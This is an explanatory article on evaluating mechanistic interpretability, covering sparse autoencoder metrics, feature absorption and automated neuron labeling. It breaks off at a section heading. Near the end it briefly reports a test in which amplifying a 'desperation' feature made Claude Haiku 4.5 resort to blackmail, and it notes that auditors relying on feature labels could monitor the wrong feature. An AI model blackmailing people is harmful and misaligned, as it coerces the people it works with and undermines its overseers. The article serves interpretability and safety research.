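# How progress in mechanistic interpretability is measured and reported

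## Why progress is hard to measure inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers design the training process that sets the weights, but they usually do not know what procedure the trained network follows. Researchers in the field look for parts with a recognizable job and try to work out how they combine to produce an answer. Many hope this will make AI systems safer, for example by exposing deception that does not show in a model's output.

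In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the modern field to studies of image classifiers in the online journal *Distill* and to "Circuits", a research program from 2020 that treated networks as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers then applied the approach to language models, and by mid-2024 they were extracting millions of candidate concepts from commercial systems. Such results have been hard to check. Barez and colleagues call the lack of standardized evaluation a persistent challenge, because different methods come with incompatible metrics.

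### From input text to the next word

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the word "she" can pick up information about a person from an earlier sentence. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each position separately and computes new information from what is already there. Both components add their results to the existing list, and nothing gets overwritten:

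state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. It then adds that token to the input and repeats the process.

Everything the network computes along the way is an *activation*. For the prompt "the capital of France is", the activations are all the numbers that arise between reading the prompt and producing "Paris". A *neuron* is one of the network's own built-in units, and a simple one might take a large value on the word "blue" and stay near zero otherwise. A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "this text is in French". (A direction here is a fixed weighted combination of many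 activations.)

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular behavior. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model will often predict C. In small transformers, one attention head writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a later head uses that information to attend to C and makes C more likely as the next token.

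To test claims of this kind, researchers interfere with the model while it runs. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting a neuron to zero to see whether the model gets worse at French. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher can run the model on "the capital of Italy is", copy one component's activation into a run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If it does, the component carries information about which country the prompt names. Even when it works, the test detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it cannot locate the knowledge that the answer should be a city.

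### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons in a network are active on several unrelated things, so the obvious approach of analyzing the network neuron by neuron often fails. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, for neurons that recognize compound terms such as "prime factors". It found many that separated its test phrases almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of other phrases. Researchers still dispute how far this rules out neurons as a unit of analysis, as the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) indicates.

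The most influential explanation for such mixed neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network packs more concepts into its activations than it has neurons or dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it in a very small network given five artificial features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranging their directions in a pentagon.

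*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a still smaller case that makes the mechanism clear. Suppose a single number has to store two features, each either on (1) or off (0), as the first minus the second. Then +1 means only the first is on, −1 means only the second is on, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and give 0, the same as when neither is on. If each is on independently with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*². A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when *p* is 1%. A decoder that can only fit a straight line never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are.

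Researchers often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, and most probes are linear. In the example above, a linear probe would do badly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly, so researchers cannot conclude from a low probe score that a feature is absent.

A space with *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. If a network uses these almost perpendicular directions to represent features, then when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. The network can tolerate this interference if most features are off most of the time.

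It is less certain whether large language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize from their toy networks to real ones, and four years later Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons can also mix features in networks that have enough neurons for every feature, so mixing alone does not prove that a network has too few.

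Still, if superposition is roughly right, researchers need a method that can find more directions than there are neurons. The most popular one is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. An SAE has a large dictionary of directions, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each item in the dictionary is a *latent*, a candidate feature. Training minimizes the sum of two quantities:

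loss = reconstruction error + λ × total latent activity

The first term penalizes the SAE for failing to reproduce the original activations. The second penalizes it for using the latents heavily, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Researchers have to choose λ, which sets the relative weight of the two terms.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. One latent was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

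### The missing answer key

A researcher who builds a program to recognize dogs in photographs can check its answers against labels that people have given the photographs, known as the *ground truth*. No such labels exist for the inside of a large language model. Nobody has a list of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet to compare with 34 million latents. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features were missing, but thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude.

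Researchers have no agreed definition of a "feature", so it is hard even to say what a complete and correct list of a network's features would contain. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and were not satisfied with any. Defining a feature as any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", while requiring it to be a concept that people understand would exclude anything a network has discovered that people have not. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this definition was slightly circular.

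Interpretability researchers have acknowledged much of this themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published in peer-reviewed form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025, brought together 29 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofit groups, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. They divide the work into three steps: decomposing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. They are most critical of validation, writing that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" and that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. Researchers do have ground truth for small networks that they have built by hand or compiled from a known program, but a method that works on those may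 still fail on a model that learned its own solution.

### Four questions about a "French text" feature

Researchers have no answer key, so they rely on indirect evidence, and different kinds of evidence bear on different claims. Suppose a team trains an SAE on a language model and claims that one latent is a "French text" feature. This claim raises at least four questions, each with its own kind of score.

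| Question | What researchers do | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dictionary reproduce the activity? | Replace the model's activations with the SAE's version of them | Reconstruction error, or how much worse the model then predicts text |
| Does the label fit? | Compare where the latent is active with where the text is French | Share of the latent's activity that falls on French, and share of French text that activates it |
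| Does the feature cause anything? | Ablate or amplify the latent | Change in the model's predictions on French and on other text |
| Is knowing this useful? | Use the latent for a job, such as sorting documents by language | Performance against a *baseline*, a simpler or random method |

A good score for reproducing the activity means that the dictionary's latents together retain most of the information in the activations. It provides very little evidence about the French latent in particular, and a dictionary can score well without containing any latent that a person would label "French".

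It is hard to check whether a neuron's label is correct. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found single neurons in the Pythia models that were active almost exclusively on French. The paper recorded activations on every token to rule out a neuron for French *nouns*. However, one such neuron also fired on French names in text that was not French. The label could be wrong, or the network's concept could be something like "associated with France". The paper suggests that the neuron probably has a single meaning but that this is extremely difficult to prove, because a proof would require defining French and then searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions, which random samples tend to miss.

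The same team tested causation by ablating the neuron, which means fixing it at zero. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, this raised the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) by an average of 8% per French sequence and left other text almost unaffected. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The label could be equally accurate in both cases. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons against 12,000, and plausibly many of them contribute to predicting French. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated French SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Predictions suffered much more on French than on other languages, and ablating several French latents at once harmed French predictions more than the separate effects would suggest.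 A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a feature does not matter.

How useful a sparse autoencoder's latents are depends on what other tools are available. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used latents to identify the language of a text and got results comparable to those of fastText, a text classifier from 2017. Anyone who only wants to sort documents by language therefore already had a tool that works about as well. The paper argues for the latents because a person can inspect what each one responds to, which is a different benefit from accuracy and needs a different test.

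A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words. They propose a finer scale with six levels of claim. The lowest is that the activations contain some information about the concept, and the highest is that an account of the features correctly predicts what the network will do under changes that the researchers did not use to build the account. Barez and colleagues divide the evidence differently and also require, for all four questions, that a finding hold under changes that should not matter, such as a different random *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

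### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

Most of these scores are *proxy metrics*, which measure something convenient in place of the understanding researchers want. Templeton and colleagues studied in detail how to lower their training loss, but they called the loss only a proxy for interpretability and could not say how to tell whether they had chosen the right balance between accuracy and sparsity. In their experience, a low loss tended to go with interpretable features, within the range of settings they tried.

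Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In an extreme case, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a large enough dictionary could assign a separate latent to every example in its data. It would reconstruct the data very well with only one latent active at a time, but the dictionary would explain nothing because it would amount to a copy of the data.

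Milder versions occur in practice. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of one latent for "begins with *e*" and another for "elephant". Both should be active on the word "elephant", but the sparsity penalty favors activating only one. Training can therefore produce a latent that means "begins with *e*, except *elephant*", which improves the score but no longer matches the original concept. For the same reason, a "French text" latent could fail to activate on French legal prose if a narrower latent already covered it. Templeton and colleagues encountered the general problem when they tried a differently shaped sparsity penalty. Their proxy metrics improved but the features became less interpretable, for reasons the researchers did not know.

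Sharkey and colleagues conclude that sparsity stops being a good proxy for interpretability under enough optimization pressure. They suggest that other proxies, such as the length of the shortest description of the activations, might do better, but say that perhaps no proxy metric is sufficient. The most demanding test they propose compares interpretability tools with other methods on real tasks that were not chosen to favor the tools. Such tests were still relatively uncommon when they wrote, and the tools had not proved consistently useful in them.

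## How much of a model's activity a feature dictionary reproduces

Most papers that introduce a new kind of sparse autoencoder first report how closely its output matches the input activations. These scores take little compute and need no labels.

### From an activation to its reconstruction

An SAE takes in the activation *x* at one position in a text, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *z*, with one number per latent, and its decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*, written x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, write the basic design like this:

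z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training sets the weight tables W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_pre and b_enc. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns many latents off. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, so the second line adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value in *z*. In these symbols, the training loss introduced earlier (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) is:

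loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce the activation exactly at strengths 3 and 4, and the latent for (0.6, 0.8) reproduces it exactly on its own at strength 5. The penalty is lower for the single latent because the total activity is 5 rather than 7.

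The penalty also makes that latent too weak. At strength *z* the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 4.5, although the correct strength is 5. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty to avoid this shrinkage. Their TopK design keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose the sparsity directly.

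### Sparsity, variance explained and dead latents

The usual measure of sparsity is *L0*, the average number of latents active on a token. The usual measure of accuracy is the *mean squared error* (MSE), the average of ‖x − x̂‖². Its size depends on the scale of the model's activations, so researchers compare it with the error they would get by always guessing the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (MSE of the SAE / MSE of guessing the average)

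If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the SAE gives 20, the SAE explains 80% of the variance. Definitions vary slightly between papers. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error, so an SAE whose output was always wrong by the same fixed amount would score 100%.

A *dead latent* is one that never, or almost never, becomes active. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not been active in 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents, partly by adding a loss term that uses dead latents to model the remaining error. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive, so a large share of a dictionary's latents can go unused.

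### Loss recovered

Variance explained treats all errors of the same size alike, but a small error in a direction that later layers rely on may do more damage than a large error elsewhere. Researchers therefore also substitute x̂ for *x* while the model runs, let the remaining layers finish, and measure how well the model predicts the next token. They often convert the result into a score called *loss recovered*:

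loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's output replaces the activation, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activation. For example, if a model's normal loss is 3.0 and it rises to 3.2 with the SAE and to 10.0 with zeros, the loss recovered is (10.0 − 3.2)/(10.0 − 3.0) = 6.8/7.0, or about 97%.

High scores are easy to reach on this scale, so that score does not mean the copy is nearly perfect. The zeroed model is barely better than random guessing among 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 50,000). An SAE that raised the loss to 3.7 would therefore still recover 90%. Comparing the rise of 0.2 with the differences in loss between models is more informative. Loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training, so a much smaller model from the same family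 might also have a loss of 3.2. In that case, inserting the SAE raises the loss as much as switching to the smaller model.

The score also depends on what researchers set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, while zeroing one MLP's output removes only that MLP's contribution and usually raises the loss much less. If L_zero were 5.0 in the example, the same rise from 3.0 to 3.2 would give a score of 90%. Scores from different parts of a model are therefore hard to compare.

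Even a large change in training can seem to have little effect when measured by loss recovered. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a hundredfold increase in training data for one SAE design on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, raised loss recovered from 0.948 to 0.958, which reduced the unrecovered part by about a fifth. Over the same range, an automated interpretability score rose from 0.687 to 0.763.

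### Loss as equivalent training compute

OpenAI's remedy in 2024 was to restate the loss as an amount of training compute, the calculation used to train a model. Researchers first measure how loss falls as compute increases across a family of models. They then find the compute needed to train a model to a loss of L_SAE and divide it by the compute used to train the original model.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but with its output substituted for the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) listed this among the method's limitations and suggested that a full map of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. The 10% figure is now mainly of historical interest, and it covers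 one SAE at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. It still shows that the same result can look much better when reported as loss recovered than as equivalent compute.

The conversion needs a reliable curve of loss against compute, which a company may have for its own models but outside researchers often lack. Recent papers mostly still use the simpler scores. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the change in loss and variance explained, and *Aligned Training* (2026) reports variance explained and recovered loss. The change in loss avoids the arbitrary zero point, but readers still have to judge how much a rise of 0.2 matters.

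### The curve of error against sparsity

An SAE can usually reduce its error by activating more latents, so an error figure means little without the corresponding L0. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of one design at different sparsity levels and plot error against L0. A new design counts as better if its curve lies below the old one, which means smaller errors with the same number of active latents.

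This was the main test for new designs in 2023 and 2024. Gated SAEs determine which latents are active separately from how strongly they are active. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 latents, TopK had a better curve than the basic ReLU design and a curve comparable to that of Gated SAEs.

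Such comparisons are fair only between dictionaries of the same size. Choosing one latent out of 32,768 conveys 15 bits of information, while choosing one out of 16 million conveys about 24, so a larger dictionary can carry more information at the same L0. The extreme case is the dictionary described earlier, which stores a copy of every example.

The curve can also mislead when dictionaries are the same size. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but they differed in how many true features they recovered. TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU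 and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, almost all of which were among the most frequent.

The same team then tested how much good reconstruction depends on learning the right directions in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. A normal JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. With its directions frozen at random values, it still explained 58%. When the directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, it explained 79%. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two at right angles.)

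The 79% is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because directions can learn a good deal while staying close to their starting points. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. The frozen version is the cleaner baseline, and it explains more than half of the variance without learning any directions.

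In some cases the curve ranks designs in the wrong order. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built activations from 16,384 known features, some nested inside others as "golden retriever" is inside "dog". The Matching Pursuit design, which picks latents one at a time to fit whatever remains unexplained, explained the most variance, but its latents matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation from smaller portions of the dictionary, explained less variance but matched the features best. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but matched the true features less well, because it exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

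Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on real language models using *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations. Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse on the traditional measures but much better at separating independent concepts. The researchers call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

In *feature splitting*, a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those with a capital "L". Either level of detail could be useful, and reconstruction scores don't measure which one the model uses. Latents can also be too coarse. Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE on the latent directions of another SAE and split a latent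 for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

*Feature absorption* is more harmful, because it leaves gaps that are easy to miss. The earlier latent that means "begins with *e*, except *elephant*" is an example. Training favors absorption because it can lower L0 and the penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1 on the word "short". An SAE with a separate latent for each has two active latents and a total activity of 2. Alternatively, the "short" latent can point along the sum of the two directions, and the "starts with S" latent can stay off. The SAE then reproduces the activation perfectly with one active latent and a total activity of √2, about 1.4.

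Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another.

They then found the same thing in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with "S" but was inactive on "short", where a more specific latent was active. Ablating the specific latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The missing first-letter information had moved into the "short" latent, and the model was using it from there.

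The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Enlarging a dictionary to reduce its error may therefore make its latents less reliable as detectors. The test covered only first letters, which were chosen because the right answers are known. The team thought their count was probably too low because it missed cases in which several latents shared the absorbed feature. SAEBench includes an adapted version of this measure. Absorption would matter most for uses such as detecting deception, where a latent that seems to work could miss cases with no obvious pattern.

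### Structure in the unexplained error

Gao and colleagues could fit their measurements of SAE error much better by assuming that some error would remain at any dictionary size. Missing features alone would not explain this remainder, because larger dictionaries should steadily remove the error that missing features cause. The researchers suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or simply noise.

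*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the error, x − x̂, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error on average, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was usually even easier to predict, and large SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

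In the middle layers studied most closely, the part of the error that the linear formula could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. New SAEs trained on this part reconstructed it poorly and had less interpretable latents, which suggests that it contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could capture. It still raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so it is not harmless noise. The prediction that it would persist in much larger SAEs is an extrapolation.

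Researchers have also disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually damaging. As Engels and colleagues recount, Gurnee found in 2024 that substituting an SAE's output raised a model's loss more than a random change of the same size. Two later studies found that this gap disappeared when they replaced the random change with a change along the difference between two real activations. A random direction was probably too weak a baseline, because it may have little to do with how activations normally vary.

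It is still unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the model and how much from the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations made only of sparse, linear features, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents. In the test with rare features, the SAEs still failed to explain about 29% of the variance. A large error on a real model is therefore weak evidence that the model represents concepts as something other than sparse, linear features.

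## Whether a feature or neuron has a meaning that can be stated

A dictionary can reproduce a model's activations well even if none of its latents means anything to a person. Researchers therefore also test whether they can put into words what a latent or neuron responds to. They usually begin by running the model on a large collection of texts, sorting the texts by how strongly they activate the latent or neuron, and reading the top ten or twenty. If all of these are in French, they label it "French text".

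### Reading the strongest examples

A label found this way can depend heavily on the choice of texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described past events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who saw only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a label that failed on the other two.

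The team called this an interpretability illusion and measured how common it was. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a unit's strongest examples or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons), and 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. A recognizable pattern among the top examples is therefore very weak evidence that the network uses that particular unit to represent something.

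This happens mostly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset's sentences occupy their own region of the space of possible activations. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close to one another, so they tend to have something in common, but those sentences differ from one dataset to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found words that became steadily more or less frequent as certain neurons' activations increased, so some of the apparent meanings may have been real. They recommended testing every label on several datasets.

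A unit can also respond to one kind of thing when it is strongly active and to a mixture of things when it is weakly active. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) therefore divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One author rated 412 intervals blind, from 162 neurons and SAE latents in a small one-layer model. The rubric covered how confident and specific a description was, and whether it fitted both the unit's activations and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median interval for a latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The descriptions fitted intervals with stronger activations better than those with weaker ones.

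### Labels written and scored by language models

People can't rate millions of latents by hand, so *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote a short label for a neuron based on texts that activated it. Then, given only the label and some new texts, it predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. In this method, called *simulation scoring*, the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

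Suppose the "French text" latent has activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0 on the four words "She said bonjour twice". If the judge predicts 0, 0, 5 and 0, the correlation is 1, because correlation ignores overall scale. If the judge also predicts 5 on "twice", the correlation falls to 0.58.

OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. A little over 1,000 labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. These figures are now of historical interest, but later work used the method as a template.

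Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed simpler tasks in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They argued that a label should mainly separate texts that activate a latent from texts that do not, since a latent is inactive on nearly everything. Simulation usually tests only activating texts. In *detection*, the judge reads a whole text and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge predicts whether the latent is active on them.

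| Method | What the judge predicts | Cost per 100,000 latents, with Llama 70B as judge | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the latent is on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the latent is active anywhere in a text | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |

For the human ratings, people judged on a four-point scale how well a label described a text. These ratings covered 81 latents, so the differences in the last column are not very reliable. Paulo and colleagues recommend using detection and fuzzing together. A label that names the right tokens but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

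*Semantic Regexes* (2025) used a typical setup for detection, with 50 activating texts and 50 random ones, each 32 tokens long. Imagine that a judge with the label "French text" finds 40 of the 50 activating texts and wrongly flags 5 of the 50 others. It gets 80% of the first group right and 90% of the second:

balanced accuracy = (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%

Random guessing would score 50%.

### What the scores leave out

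An accuracy of 85% on this test can be misleading, because half of the test texts activate the latent, and in ordinary text the share is far smaller. Suppose the latent is active in one text out of every 1,000. Among 100,000 texts, the judge would find 80 of the 100 that activate it and wrongly flag 10% of the other 99,900, which is 9,990 texts. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged texts would activate the latent. The label could still be a fair summary for someone browsing a dictionary, but it would be a poor basis for predicting when the latent is active.

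A label that is too broad can also score well when the counterexamples are random texts. Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and its label is "the word *stop*". Few random texts contain "stop", so the judge correctly rejects nearly all of them and the label gets an excellent score. The judge would wrongly accept "the bus stop", but the test is unlikely to include that phrase. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that developed detection and fuzzing, acknowledges that both are biased toward recall (finding the activating texts) and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. The problem grows as dictionaries get larger and their latents more specific. A harder test would use counterexamples that resemble the activating texts.

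Labels can also be too narrow. When Paulo and colleagues showed the labeling model only the strongest examples, it wrote concise, specific labels that did worse on weaker activations. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, the labels covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Writing and testing labels on only the strongest examples hides this trade-off.

The scores are also noisy. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that choices in the scoring procedure affect the scores more than the SAE's design does, and that scores can be surprisingly high even for SAEs trained on networks with random weights.

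Huang, Geiger and colleagues (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023) applied stricter tests to OpenAI's GPT-2 labels. They first tested whether a neuron was active on all the texts that referred to the concept in its label, and only those. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates. They then intervened on the neurons to see whether the model used them to process the concept, and found little or no causal effect. A label that correlates well with a neuron's strongest activations can therefore be wrong about both the neuron's inputs and its role.

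### Scores without written labels

A latent may get a low label score because it responds to unrelated things, or because the labeling model described a clear pattern badly. Some patterns may also be easy to recognize but hard to put into words. To separate these cases, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removed the label from the test.

In their main method, *intruder detection*, a judge sees five short texts and has to pick the one that does not activate the latent. The other four activate it at a similar strength. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and averaged 65% accuracy. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. With texts from the strongest activations, average accuracy rose to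 78%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although it usually rated latents somewhat less interpretable. This is encouraging evidence that a model could replace human judges, but both humans had designed the test. A version that takes much less compute, using a small model to measure how similar the texts are, correlated less with the human scores (0.48).

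The method can also show whether a latent means the same thing at every strength. Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B five texts that activated the same latent, four strongly and one weakly. Llama picked out the weak one 51% of the time, so many latents must respond to something different, or to a different degree of the same thing, when they are weakly active. If latents were on/off detectors for one concept, the weak example would look like the rest.

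Intruder detection measures whether a latent's texts have something recognizable in common. The strongest examples for the random directions in BERT also had something recognizable in common, so those directions would probably have passed. A good score therefore does not establish that the model uses the latent.

### Testing what a unit does to the output

Some units are easier to describe by their effects than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation. No simple description fitted the texts that activated it, and its detection score was only 0.6.

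They proposed *intervention scoring* for such cases. The model writes one text normally and another while researchers steer it with the latent. A judge then estimates how probable the label is given each text:

score = average of [log P(label | steered text) − log P(label | normal text)]

If the label "reputation" has a probability of 0.2% after the normal text and 2% after the steered text, the score for that pair is the natural log of 10, about 2.3. Very strong steering can make a model repeat one word, which is easy to label. Comparisons are therefore fair only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. In Gemma, latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so some latents that look meaningless from their inputs may have a clear effect on the output.

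The opposite case, in which features that look alike have different effects, is a bigger problem for safety work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an experiment with the question "What is the color of grass?". Two features in a trained dictionary were active on the same token of the prompt. Both had top examples about the color green in code, and both directly promoted green-related tokens. When the researchers inhibited one, the model answered "Red", but when they inhibited the other, it still answered "Green".

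The researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each one influenced. They ranked these connections by the weights between the features and by how often the features were active together. The feature that had shown no effect was connected to features for hexadecimal color codes, the notation that web pages use. So they asked the model for the hex value of green while inhibiting that feature, and its answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

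They then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which would change the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group. A score of 0 meant it always put the right one first, and a random order would average 0.5. With only the top activating examples, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved the score to 0.446, and adding the later features instead improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355, which in a group of five would put the right feature between second and third place on average.

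Ten groups is a small sample, the researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Still, labels are usually based on top examples, which here gave almost no information about which feature mattered. The team had the same problem when looking for features behind a concerning behavior. Of several features related to "desperation", only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers amplified it. That feature connected to later features that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. An auditor who relied on the labels could easily have monitored the wrong feature.

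### The 2026 case for neurons

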